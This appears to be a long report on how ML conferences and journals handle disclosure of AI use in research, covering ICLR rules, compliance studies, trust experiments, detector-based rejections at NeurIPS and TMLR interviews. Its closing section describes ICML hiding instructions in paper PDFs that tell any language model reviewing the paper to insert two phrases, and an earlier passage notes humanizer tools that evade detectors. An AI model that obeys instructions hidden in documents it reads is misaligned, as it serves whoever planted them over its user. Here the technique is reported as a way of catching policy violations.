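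ICLR's 2026 rule made copying tempting because the penalty was potentially severe and the required content was vague. A general denial of everything except polishing looked safe and was hard to disprove. Almost half of the ICLR statements listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI, although respondents considered this the least necessary detail. Such a list is more useful than respondents thought if it covers the right tasks, as the one in the ThinkSafe paper does.

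Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a standard template in which authors have to account for their use of AI in specific tasks. They divide the 21 tasks into three groups by rating. Disclosure would be mandatory for generating synthetic data, developing theoretical models and proposing hypotheses, the three tasks with an average rating of at least 3.5. It would be recommended for the 13 tasks between 2.5 and 3.5, and optional for the other five. Authors would state whether they used AI for each mandatory task, describe how they reviewed the results and accept responsibility. Mohapatra and Pruthi would also put the mandatory tasks on the submission form, where reviewers and area chairs could find them easily.

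### ICLR's rule for 2027

For its 2027 conference, with papers due in September 2026, ICLR made an AI-use section compulsory in every paper. The section doesn't count towards the page limit. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* lists 12 tasks that authors must disclose and 16 that it recommends disclosing. Generating synthetic datasets is first on the required list.

The organisers also supply a template, though authors may use their own wording. It is almost identical to the one that Mohapatra and Pruthi propose, and most of the tasks are the same too, but the organisers moved several of them into a stricter group:

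| Task | Mohapatra and Pruthi's proposal | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic datasets | Mandatory | Required |
| Proposing hypotheses | Mandatory | Required |
| Designing experiments | Recommended | Required |
| Cleaning and reformatting a dataset | Recommended | Required |
| Translation | Recommended | Required |
| Creating or editing code | Recommended | Recommended |
| Drafting parts of the paper | Recommended | Recommended |
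| Editing the paper | Optional | Recommended |

They also required disclosure for tasks that were not in the survey, including proofs, implementing methods and interpreting results. The new rule is looser than the 2026 rule on help with writing. For example, an author who used a model to write the introduction was required to disclose it under the 2026 rule, but disclosure is now only recommended.

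The new rule is clearly better for anyone interested in data. Under it, *Deep Ignorance* would need an AI-use statement mentioning the papers a model rewrote as training data for the filter. The statement should probably mention the filtering too, because removing documents is a way of cleaning a dataset.

Labelling is surprisingly missing from both lists. When Mohapatra and Pruthi sorted the statements by task, they counted annotation as qualitative analysis, and ICLR requires authors to disclose AI support for that. But few researchers would look under "qualitative and thematic data analysis" for a classifier that marks replies as harmful. Mohapatra and Pruthi's own AI-use statement omits Gemini's labelling, even though they wrote the category that covers it. In the invented study of chatbot replies, the authors would clearly have to disclose the model that wrote the requests, but they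 could easily overlook the one that produced the 12% figure.

Coding help is also hard to classify. ICLR requires disclosure when AI implements a method and only recommends it when AI creates or edits code, but implementing a method in machine learning mostly means writing code. Two honest teams using the same assistant could therefore disagree about whether they must disclose it.

The template leaves out the model's name because fewer than half of the survey respondents wanted it included, though authors are free to add it. A team that completes the template as written could therefore disclose that AI generated its dataset without identifying the model. If someone later discovered a fault in a particular model, they couldn't tell from the statement whether the dataset was affected.

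The stricter rule on translation may harm the people it applies to. Authors who disclose translation help reveal during anonymous review that they are probably not native speakers of English. Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that this could reinforce reviewers' biases, and suggest hiding disclosures of language help until the review is over. ICLR's policy does not provide for this, and reviewers see the statement in the paper.

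### What authors wrote in 2027

The best early evidence on compliance is a by-product of an experiment. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read the AI-use statements in 160 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions and sorted them by the most that AI had done:

| Most extensive use disclosed | Papers |
|---|---|
| Writing, including translation, literature search and figures | 61 |
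| Help with code | 37 |
| Help with research, such as ideas, analysis or proofs | 37 |
| Work done largely by an AI agent, such as running experiments | 24 |
| AI only as part of the method | 1 |

The researchers chose only papers that had the section, so their sample of 160 can't show how many authors ignored the rule. But 98 of the 160 disclosed something beyond help with writing. In the previous year's statements, only 16.1% mentioned code, the second most common use that Mohapatra and Pruthi report. The two studies sorted tasks differently, and the tools had improved in the meantime, so the change can't be attributed to the new rule alone. The true share may be higher than 98 in 160, because Leysen and colleagues put every vague statement at the lowest level it could mean.

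No authors in the sample stated that they had used no AI. If 2% of papers had included that claim, a sample of 160 would almost certainly have contained at least one. Such claims are therefore very rare, at least among authors who included the section.

Most of the statements include a declaration of responsibility, up from 23% the year before, and most include a report that the authors reviewed or verified the AI's work. The obvious explanation is the template, which contains a ready-made sentence for each, so the increase is weak evidence that authors did more checking. The template already includes "We have reviewed all AI-assisted work", followed by a space for details. An author who leaves the sentence in and skips the details has claimed a check that may never have happened. Most of the statements also refer only to "generative AI tools", the template's phrase, and name no model.

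Some statements remain too vague to be useful. Leysen and colleagues quote one that mentions "data generation" without explaining which data the AI generated or for what purpose. It mentions synthetic data, as the rule requires, but a reader can't tell whether a model wrote the whole test set or a few practice examples. Leysen and colleagues did not count how many statements mention synthetic data, so nobody knows yet whether the 2.1% has risen. Mohapatra and Pruthi's code is public, and somebody could run it on the 2027 papers after changing the instructions, which focus Gemini on AI help with the manuscript.

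ICLR has not yet reported how it enforced the new rule, and decisions on the papers are due in December 2026. Its guidelines warn of desk rejection for papers that exceed the page limit or reveal the authors' names, but they specify no penalty for leaving out the AI-use section. A false statement would be hard to detect, because an area chair can see that a section is missing but not that a model designed an experiment the authors describe as their own.

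### Whether honesty costs anything

Authors also have a reason to understate AI's role if reviewers hold it against them. To test whether reviewers do, Leysen and colleagues took 150 of the papers and replaced only the body of the AI-use section. Six AI reviewers rated the versions, producing 23,652 reviews. The ratings did not differ significantly between a statement of no AI use and statements that disclosed help with writing, code or research.

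Three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower ratings when the statement disclosed that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. The largest drop, from Google's Gemini 4 Argon, was 0.48 points on a scale of 0 to 10. All six gave lower ratings when the statement attributed everything to AI. In a simulated conference where a single AI reviewer decided and only one paper disclosed an agent, authors who disclosed lost 8 to 18 percentage points more of their acceptances to the statistically significant drops than they would have to a simple second review.

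That is a considerable penalty for disclosing the kind of work that readers would most want to know about. But the experiment tested only one wording for each level of use, and its statement about the agent was blunter than most real ones, in which authors tend to write that AI "assisted" or "helped". The experiment also had no human reviewers. Earlier research on people, which Leysen and colleagues review, is mixed. In some studies, people had less trust in those who disclosed AI use, while in another, machine-learning experts rated abstracts higher when they knew how much of the text came from a model.

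Disclosure can occasionally protect authors. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that if a detector wrongly flags a paper, a statement made at submission is evidence of how much AI the authors used. Such a statement helps most at a conference that allows the disclosed use but punishes people for hiding it.

Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences keep requiring the statement but consider hiding it from AI reviewers. That would stop the statement from lowering the rating of a paper that discloses an agent's work. But a reviewer who doesn't know that a model wrote the test questions can't ask whether they resemble real ones. Authors would still have to describe the generator in the methods section, where NeurIPS already wants it.

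## Scholarly journals: many rules, few disclosures

Journals publish far more research than machine-learning conferences, and most leading ones now have rules on AI-assisted writing. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals from the top quarter of their fields to find out whether these rules make a difference. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI help with writing, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without disclosure. The other 1,529 had no rule that He and Bu could find. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, bringing the share to about 85%.

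AI-assisted writing still increased steeply from 2023. He and Bu studied 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025 and found no significant difference in this growth between journals with a rule and journals without one. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, about one in a thousand. By comparison, 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 had an AI-use statement.

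The result about growth is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Nearly all the rules allow AI help with writing as long as authors disclose it, so there was little reason to expect the rules to reduce AI use. He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its rule, so they counted a journal that adopted one in December 2024 as having had it all along. Their test compares at most 53 monthly growth rates per group, which is too few to detect a modest effect. It makes more sense to judge a disclosure rule by whether authors disclose their use of AI.

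### Estimating AI help from word counts

Models use some words much more often than people do. In an invented example, "pivotal" appears in 2% of the abstracts that people write alone and in 22% of those that a model has revised. If the word now appears in 5% of all abstracts, the share of revised abstracts, *α*, has to satisfy

5 = 2 × (1 − *α*) + 22 × *α*

which gives 15%. He and Bu did this for all the adjectives in the abstracts at once and took the share that best fitted the whole pattern.

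The method can't identify individual papers. In the example of 1,000 abstracts, "pivotal" would appear in 17 of the 850 that people wrote alone and in 33 of the 150 that a model revised. An editor who accused everyone using the word would be wrong about a third of the time and would still miss 117 revised abstracts. Word counts also can't distinguish a paper that a model translated from one that it wrote. He and Bu warn that formulaic technical prose or non-native English can look like a model's writing.

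In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) used full texts and a simpler calculation. Gray counted the papers containing at least two of eight words, including "crucial" and "pivotal", and projected the count for 2024 from the fastest growth in the years before ChatGPT. The projection was 848,699 papers and the actual count was 1,580,170, a surplus equal to 12.2% of the year's papers. There was almost no surplus for colour words such as "red" and "blue", which models have no obvious tendency to overuse.

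Other sets of words gave estimates between 2.4% and 11.6%, so 12% is the highest of several. However, the projection is conservative, and some authors now avoid the best-known words. After researchers publicised a list of these words in spring 2024, several became rarer, while lesser-known ones kept spreading.

He and Bu's data imply a higher figure for the first quarter of 2025, when about 17% of papers had AI help. They estimate that AI-assisted papers outnumbered disclosures by about 40 to 1 that quarter, and 0.43% of papers had a disclosure. Neither study goes beyond the middle of 2025, and the current share is probably higher.

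### What the search for disclosures counted

He and Bu's program first searched for terms such as "ChatGPT" near words such as "used" or "assisted" and found 2,560 passages. They then used a language model to select the passages that disclosed help with writing. They instructed it to ignore models that were only part of the research, so a paper that described a model-written dataset in its methods section didn't count. As with the 2.1% at ICLR, we can learn almost nothing from the result about how often authors disclose generated data.

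Other searches also found few disclosures. Gray found 1,551 among roughly 2.6 million articles from 2024, or 0.06%. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) checked 100 recent papers from selective venues and found two disclosure statements, one of which said that the authors had used no AI.

Some of this undisclosed use breaks no rule, because many publishers exempt help with grammar. Word counts can't separate exempt uses from the rest. The disclosure rate has also been rising since early 2023, when it was 0.01%, but the rules may not be the reason. Two-thirds of the 76 disclosures came from journals with a rule, and about 70% of the journals had one, so authors may have been no more likely to disclose where a rule required it.

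### Why authors stay silent

Some authors don't realise a rule applies to them. Ahmetoglu and colleagues held design sessions with 11 academics, eight of whom had never written an AI-use statement. One professor, who also worked as an editor, said it "would never cross my mind" to declare help with language, then remembered asking a model for catchier titles.

Other authors see AI help as too ordinary to mention. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers that suggests this, and also that people rely on their own sense of what is appropriate. Authors may also forget what a model contributed, since a paper can take a year to finish. Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had worked with a model often couldn't tell a week later which ideas had been their own.

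Fear of seeming less competent is harder to fix with a clearer rule. Ahmetoglu and colleagues review research in which people judged employees who used AI help to be less competent and less motivated than employees who had help from a person. Junior researchers have the most to lose from such judgements. Gray cites a 2025 Springer Nature survey in which researchers left about half of their AI use undisclosed, while early-career researchers and doctoral students left more than three-quarters of theirs undisclosed. Fear could explain the difference, but so could less experience with journals' rules.

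Non-native speakers of English have a further reason not to disclose that they used a model for translation or heavy editing: disclosure can expose them to biased reviewers. He and Bu found that AI-assisted writing grew faster in non-English-speaking countries, so this risk affects many of the people the rules are aimed at. There is little direct evidence that they stay silent for this reason. Silence may not protect them, because readers sometimes mistake non-native English for a model's writing.

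### Does disclosure lower trust?

Authors who expect to lose trust if they disclose AI use have good evidence for this. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, and in each, people who disclosed AI use were trusted less than people who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that the experiments had more than 5,000 participants and that trust fell, for example, by 16% for a professor who graded with AI, 18% for firms that used it in advertisements and 20% for graphic designers.

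Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a person had reviewed its output. Schilke and Reimann's 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, traced the effect to a belief that people who use AI are departing from normal practice, less committed to their work and less authentic.

The participants were judging professors, firms and designers, not research papers, but an experiment closer to research had a similar result. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) reports that 402 American laypeople trusted a scientist less, and expected less accurate results, when the scientist delegated part of a project to a model rather than to a doctoral student.

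Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, got a more encouraging result from 69 people with a background in machine learning. They took abstracts of papers from before ChatGPT and had Llama 3.1 8B write two alternatives to each, one by editing the original and one from the rest of the paper. Half of the readers learned which kind of abstract they were reading, and the other half had to guess. The table shows their average trust on a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 is neutral.

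| Kind of abstract | Readers who knew | Readers who guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Written by a person, edited by a model | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Written by a model | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The guesses were right 35 times out of 98, about as often as chance. Readers who had to guess searched the style for clues, and one took a human-written abstract for a model's because the English seemed non-native. Readers who knew the source paid more attention to the content, such as whether the abstract gave any numbers. (Claude sorted these comments into themes, and a researcher checked a tenth of the sorting.)

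Akpinar and colleagues conclude that openness itself may matter more for trust than whether a model wrote the text, but their results support a narrower conclusion. They compared each average with neutral instead of comparing readers who knew the source with readers who didn't, so they didn't establish that knowing the source raised trust. Knowing appeared to raise trust in abstracts that a person had written, with or without a model's edits, but made practically no difference for abstracts that a model wrote entirely.

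The experiment also asked the second group to judge how likely it was that a model had helped, so those readers were thinking about AI when someone reading an ordinary paper might not be. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, readers of polished public health messages didn't suspect AI unless they were told. Telling them at the start made the message less credible but preserved the institution's credibility. Telling them afterwards substantially damaged trust in the source.

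Schilke and Reimann likewise found that being exposed by somebody else reduces trust more than disclosing voluntarily. This is a reason to disclose only if exposure is likely enough. If exposure reduces trust in an author three times as much as disclosure does, staying silent loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. The chance is close to zero for a grammar check that leaves no trace. Hiding that a dataset was generated is riskier, because anyone who downloads it can look for repeated phrases or a stray refusal.

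### What a form changed

The design sessions led to DAISY, an online form that asks authors about six kinds of AI help and turns the answers into a statement. Ahmetoglu and colleagues tested it with 31 academics, each of whom chose a paper of their own. The participants first read a short definition of what a statement should contain and wrote one unaided. They then filled in the form and edited the text it produced. The researchers checked each version for six details that publishers commonly request:

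| Detail | Unaided | Produced by the form | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the AI help | 77% | 84% | 77% |
| Name of the tool | 48% | 81% | 77% |
| Version | 19% | 42% | 42% |
| Where in the paper | 16% | 81% | 74% |
| Responsibility of the authors | 16% | 81% | 77% |
| Extent of the help | 13% | 74% | 71% |

The average number of details rose from 1.9 to 4.4, or 4.2 after editing, and the statements became about 127 characters longer. On a scale of 0 to 10, authors rated their comfort at 6.7 with the unaided version and 8.0 with the edited one, though the difference could be chance.

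Everyone wrote the unaided statement first, so some of the improvement may come from having a second try. The form also asks for most of the details that the researchers counted. One author's statements are better evidence that the form can help. In the unaided statement, the author disclosed only "grammar edits" with GPT-4o, but after using the form, the same author reported that ChatGPT 5.2 had also drafted or rewritten some text and generated or revised several figures and tables. Nobody checked this against a record of what the author had done, but it is hard to see why anyone would invent extra AI use.

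The form has a serious gap for safety papers because none of its six categories covers generating or labelling a dataset. An author could report a model-written test set under "analytical support" or add it by hand, but the form has no prompt for it.

### Four reasons to disclose

The case for disclosure usually combines four premises:

1. Readers should know who did the work, so that credit goes to the right people.
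2. Other researchers need to know how the authors got their results in order to repeat them.
3. Models make characteristic mistakes, and readers should know where to look for them.
4. Somebody must answer for every part of a paper.

Credit is a weak reason to disclose proofreading, since readers don't give authors credit for punctuation, and few authors would name a colleague who corrected it. It is a stronger reason to disclose generated data. A team that publishes 2,000 test requests gets citations for them, and people will judge its work differently depending on whether it wrote the requests by hand over three months or had a model write them in an afternoon. A team that used a model may still deserve credit for a good design.

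Reproducibility doesn't apply to proofreading, since nobody needs to repeat the grammar check to repeat the experiment. If researchers release a generated dataset, others can rerun the test without knowing what wrote it. But to make a second dataset and see whether the result holds, they need the model's version and the instructions it was given, and even those won't help if the company has withdrawn the model.

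A warning about errors has some value for edited prose. A model might change "may reduce harm" to "reduces harm", and an author who skims the edit could miss it. Readers can usually catch this by comparing the sentence with the results, even if the edit wasn't disclosed. Mistakes in generated data are much harder to recognise without knowing their source. The gap between 25% and 88% in Anthropic's power-seeking questions seemed to come from the model being tested until researchers compared the human-written and model-written sets. Warning readers about errors is the strongest of the four reasons for disclosure, and it applies almost entirely to data, code and analysis.

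Accountability is a weaker argument for disclosure than people tend to assume, because authors are responsible for their errors, from a misplaced comma to a reversed answer key, whether or not they mention a model. Disclosure does help others hold them responsible. A reviewer who knows that a model wrote the labels can ask how many of them the authors read, but has no equally useful question to ask about proofreading.

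The four premises therefore strongly support disclosing generated data but only weakly support disclosing proofreading. Resnik and Hosseini, two research ethicists whom Mirończuk cites, similarly would require disclosure when AI use is intentional and substantial, leave it optional for editing, and consider it unnecessary for incidental help such as suggested phrases.

Gray disagrees and wants authors to disclose every tool that affected the final text, or declare that they used none. Text that a model polished can look the same as text it wrote from scratch, so readers who see no statement will draw their own conclusions. Exempting copy-editing also leaves authors to decide what counts as copy-editing. If every paper must include a declaration, as with conflicts of interest, a missing one is easy to notice. Some people who would omit a fact will also not lie about it.

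The point about missing declarations is persuasive, but it doesn't require papers to disclose every grammar check. ICLR's 2026 rule covered any use, and nearly every statement mentioned editing. Journals could ask about proofreading on a private submission form, which would spare non-native speakers from identifying themselves to reviewers. In the paper itself, they could require a yes-or-no answer on whether a model generated, labelled or filtered any data.

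### Disclosure without understanding

In an article published in October 2026, Mirończuk argues that even full and honest disclosure is not enough for responsible authorship. Disclosure records what a model did, but authors also need what Mirończuk calls authorial warrant, meaning that they can explain, justify and defend their claims without treating a model's output as sufficient reason.

The distinction depends on how authors use the output. If a model collects possible references and the author judges each one, the author has delegated a routine task. If the author lets the model's list settle which research matters, the model has shaped the argument. Mirończuk calls this cognitive delegation, which can be acceptable provided the author evaluates the result suitably, even if the author couldn't have produced it from scratch. A statement that a model "suggested references" would be true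 in both cases.

The objection also applies to safety datasets. The team in the invented study of harmful chatbot replies could name its labelling model, publish the prompt and report that people checked 100 labels. Still, if nobody on the team can explain why the model counted a vague answer about toxic gas as harmful, they can't properly defend the 12% figure. Mirończuk suggests that journals that want to address responsibility should ask authors to confirm that they followed sound working practices, but concedes that a dishonest author could also sign such a statement.

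Outsiders can't test an author's understanding until they know what to ask about. Mirończuk expects the real test to come when authors defend a thesis or respond to reviewers, but a reviewer who doesn't know that a model labelled the replies will probably not ask why it treated vague answers as harmful. Mirończuk does agree that authors should document synthetic data and generated code because they belong to the method.

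Others also need a record they can check, even when an author understands the work. A researcher might explain very well why a set of questions measures power-seeking and still not know that its answer key is reversed. Someone else is more likely to find that mistake if the paper names the model that wrote the key and the authors release the questions.

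## NeurIPS and ICML in 2026: checking papers and reviews for AI-written text

A disclosure rule works only if people tell the truth about what a model did. In 2026, several machine-learning conferences began checking for AI-written text themselves. Some used an AI-text detector, a classifier that estimates whether a model wrote a passage, and some added hidden text to papers with instructions that only a model would follow. They rejected hundreds of papers based on these checks.

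### A rule that people write the paper

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view about machine learning instead of reporting new results. In 2026, authors in this track could use AI in their research but had to write the paper substantially themselves, using AI in the final text only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". They also had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. The usual NeurIPS rule, which exempts help with writing, did not apply to them.

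The track's chairs gave their reasons in a blog post (NeurIPS, 2026). A model's text is often slick but can depart from what the author meant, and reviewers then have to do the checking that the author skipped. It also becomes unclear who deserves credit for the argument. The chairs accept that a careful author could verify every line and use a model only to rephrase the author's own ideas, but a reviewer can't tell from the paper whether that happened.

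### How Pangram scores a paper

The chairs used Pangram, a commercial detector. It splits a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains text written by a model, and flags passages with a probability above 0.75. The paper's score is the share of its passages flagged, so a paper can score 100% even if people wrote much of it.

At this default length, 273 of the 969 submissions, or 28.2%, scored 100%. The chairs ran the same test on papers from another NeurIPS track and from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability:

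| Papers | Scored 50% or more | Scored 100% |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 43.7% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The FAccT papers had all passed peer review, so the 2025 row isn't a fair comparison with raw submissions. The 2022 row is more useful because those papers predate ChatGPT, and Pangram had no false positives on them. Authors in the datasets track, where new safety benchmarks often appear, were allowed to use a model to edit their prose, and many evidently did.

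Checking a paper in long passages can exaggerate how much of it a model wrote. Suppose a model rewrote 100 words in every 300 of a 6,000-word paper, and that this was enough for Pangram to flag a 300-word passage. Pangram would flag all 20 passages, and the paper would score 100%. If Pangram instead divided the paper into 60 passages of 100 words, at most a third would consist entirely of the model's text.

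The chairs therefore reran the test with passages of about 100 words, and the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Shorter passages also give the detector less evidence. Ten position papers that ChatGPT had written all scored 100% at the default length, but only seven reached 90% with the shorter passages.

### Which papers the chairs rejected

The chairs combined the scores with other information about the authors:

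| Score | Further condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 0.8 or more | An author had submitted several papers alone, at least one of them scoring this high, or had another paper rejected | 79 | Rejected |
| 0.5 or more | The author declared no AI use or made no declaration | 22 | Rejected |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | None | 123 | Asked for evidence |

In total, 178 papers (18.4%) were rejected without an ordinary appeal, and another 123 (12.7%) faced rejection unless their authors supplied evidence. The thresholds must refer to the shorter passages, because more than 400 papers scored at least 0.9 at the default length.

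The third row gave authors a strong reason to disclose. If two papers both scored 0.6, and one declared that a model had helped with the wording while the other declared no AI use, the first went to reviewers and the second was rejected. With the shorter passages, about 600 submissions scored at least 0.5, and the chairs took action against 301. The other 300 or so must have declared some AI use, or they would have fallen under the third row. The chairs therefore let through about 300 papers in which Pangram had flagged at least half the text, although the rule allowed only copy-editing.

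The rule in the second row is harder to defend. When a paper scored 0.85, its authors could normally present evidence, but not if one of them had a different paper rejected. That author may have had little to do with writing the paper that scored 0.85.

The 123 groups of authors who could appeal had until 15 June. They had to link to an online copy of the paper with its version history and mark three versions: the text before AI was used, the text just after the most substantial AI edits, and the submitted text. They also had to show that the substance was already in the first of these versions, that the AI edits added none, and that people had checked those edits afterwards. The chairs were willing to consider equivalent evidence if it was well argued.

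A version history is much better evidence than a detector score because it records how the paper was written. However, the pre-deadline policy, which the chairs reprinted, doesn't mention keeping one. Someone who wrote offline and saved over the same file could have followed the rule and still have no version history. The chairs expect such records to become normal in future years, and authors who know about the requirement beforehand can easily meet it.

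### How often is Pangram wrong?

The chairs cite audits that put Pangram's false positive rate, the share of human text it wrongly flags, below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about one of 969 papers written without AI.

There is good independent evidence that Pangram's false positive rate is very low on text written without AI. The research group Epoch AI tested the version NeurIPS used, and it flagged none of 495 human-written passages, 165 of them scientific. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found no false positives from the previous version on 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 0.02% in the company's own tests on 62,971 pieces of academic writing in English. The company warns that reference lists, dense equations and text extracted from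 PDFs are riskier, and checking a conference paper usually involves all three.

Another common worry is that detectors are biased against people who write in a second language. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2026), in *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, reviewed the audits of Pangram and found no sign of this. The detector's latest version flagged none of 15,420 documents by students writing in English as a second language. Hullman also relays the company's account of a bounty for false positives on long texts from before 2020, in which the first find was a poem that repeats the same six words four thousand times.

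Much less is known about text that people wrote and a model then edited within the rules. The chairs took a random 100-word passage from each of ten 2022 FAccT papers and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 work on it in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages after proofreading, light copy-editing or four borderline uses, which included heavy rewording and translation. It did flag the clearly forbidden uses, such as having the model write a passage from a one-sentence plan.

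Ten texts are too few to show that errors are rare. If Pangram wrongly flagged 26% of copy-edited passages, the chance of seeing no errors in ten would be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the trial is compatible with any error rate up to about 26%. The chairs repeated the trial for six permitted or borderline uses, but this adds little evidence because they used the same ten texts each time.

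The trial can't rule out an error rate as high as 26%, but the true rate may be close to zero. That figure also applies to single passages, while a paper was at risk only when Pangram flagged most of its passages. Random errors would almost never affect that many passages in one paper. But the errors may not be random, because an author who has a model edit every paragraph in the same way could trigger the same error throughout the paper.

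Karr and colleagues' results suggest that this could happen. They asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to refine the 306 old abstracts, and Pangram then flagged 64.4% of them. If that rate had applied to the chairs' copy-edited passages, the chance of ten in a row going unflagged would have been about one in 30,000, so the two tests must have measured different things. One likely reason is that Karr and colleagues told the model to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something, which goes well beyond correcting punctuation. But plenty of authors paste a paragraph into a model, ask for better English and think of the result as copy-editing.

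Pangram also misses text that someone has tried to disguise. In Epoch AI's test, it caught every passage that models wrote from a simple prompt, but it missed 25 of 99 when the models first read five samples of a scientist's work and imitated the style. In Karr and colleagues' study, it missed more than 96% of the model-written abstracts after they passed through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors. According to Masrour and colleagues, the version that NeurIPS used catches more of this text than the version Karr and colleagues tested. Even so, a detector mostly catches people who didn't try to hide their use of a model, including some who thought they had done nothing wrong.

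Authors who want to contest a score can no longer rerun the test that the chairs used, which was Pangram version 3. The Decoder (2026) reported that Pangram would keep that version available only until 30 September 2026.

### Is the reasoning circular?

Critics have accused the chairs of circular reasoning. The chairs' main evidence that many authors had broken the rule was Pangram's scores, and they then cited the number of apparent rule-breakers as a reason not to rely on authors' declarations. When a declaration of no AI use conflicted with a high score, they believed the score. Someone who distrusts the detector has no independent reason to accept the chairs' conclusions.

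The outside tests avoid the circular reasoning when an author says they used no AI on the text. The relevant error in that case is Pangram flagging half of a paper that people wrote alone, and the tests suggest this almost never happens. The threshold of 0.5 looks the harshest of the four but is probably the best supported, at least where the author denied using AI. It is less well supported where the author made no declaration, because that person may have skipped the question and used AI only for permitted editing.

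The outside tests don't help with authors who admitted using AI, since the dispute is then about how much the AI did. For them, the case depends heavily on those ten passages.

In their reply, the chairs argue that an author who uses AI heavily but responsibly is often indistinguishable from one who breaks the rule, and that the research community shouldn't have to work out which is which. Authors can avoid the problem by using less AI in the final draft or by keeping records. It is reasonable to tell authors this in advance, but it is a weaker justification for rejecting a paper without appeal when its authors learned only afterwards what proof they needed.

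### A workshop that used the detector to choose what to read

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2026 is closer to AI safety. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how models work internally, and many safety researchers hope to use it to detect dangerous behaviour. The workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The share with a single author rose from 9% to 24% over the same period. The chairs, all specialists in the field, often read an abstract three times without understanding its claims.

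The chairs used Pangram to flag abstracts that seemed heavily AI-written, and a second program to find references to works that don't exist. One of the chairs then read every flagged paper. They desk-rejected 59 papers, and only for an incomprehensible abstract or flagrantly invented references.

Either fault would justify rejection even if a person had written every word. Under this system, a detector error takes up a few minutes of the chair's time but does not harm the author. The system takes far more work than applying a threshold, which may be why large conferences hesitate to use it.

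The chairs also ran Pangram on the reviews. It classified almost every review from 2024 as human-written. By 2026, half had at least one flagged passage, and 17% were flagged throughout.

Reviews that Pangram classed as AI-written gave papers it classed the same way an average recommendation of 3.82, compared with 3.08 from human-written reviews. For a fairer comparison, the chairs looked at 24 heavily AI-written papers that had received at least one review of each kind. On these papers, the AI-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average.

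Models may give higher scores to prose like their own. Reviewers who hand the job to a model may also be the ones who would have given a lazy, generous score anyway, or human reviewers may have recognised the style and marked the paper down. With 24 papers and no random assignment, the comparison can't separate these explanations. The practical risk is the same in each case, because a weak paper has a better chance of acceptance when nobody reads it properly.

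More than 90% of the papers the workshop selected as its best had fewer than a quarter of their passages flagged, and heavily flagged papers were much less likely to be accepted. This pattern is partly a result of the selection process, since the chairs used Pangram's screen to help decide which papers to consider rejecting.

### What a score cannot show about the research

Pangram estimates whether a person or a model wrote the text. A high score doesn't show that a model had the idea, ran the experiment or made up the result. A careful researcher with poor English can do a year of good work and then have a model write the whole paper.

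A low score does not rule out the use of a model in the research. In the invented study of harmful chatbot replies from the beginning, a model wrote the test requests and produced the labels behind the 12% figure. Pangram would still score the paper at zero if people had written every sentence by hand.

Talking to the authors reveals more. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried this in August 2026 at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which Shah helps edit. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the trial. Shah picked ten papers due for desk rejection and invited their authors to talk first. One group withdrew its paper, one author was too busy and another didn't turn up.

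Shah met the other seven papers' authors and asked what problem the paper addressed, what a symbol meant, or where the text supported a claim in the abstract. For three papers, the authors couldn't answer these basic questions. Shah also found a serious error in one paper's main conclusions, and its author admitted the error. The journal rejected all ten papers.

Because these papers were already headed for rejection, the trial doesn't show how common such authors are. It does test whether authors can explain and defend their own claims, which Mirończuk says a disclosure statement can't establish. An author could pass after using a model for every sentence, but might fail after writing by hand about an experiment that an agent had run. The obvious problem is that half-hour conversations about 20,000 submissions would take 10,000 hours.

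### ICML's reviewers and the hidden phrases

Reviewers also use language models, and ICML set two policies on this for 2026. Policy A banned any use of them in reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use one to understand the paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or suggest its strengths and weaknesses. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said they would accept either.

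*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers then tried to detect reviews written by language models. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to an ordinary reader, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the file and pasted the model's answer into the form, the review would contain the two phrases.

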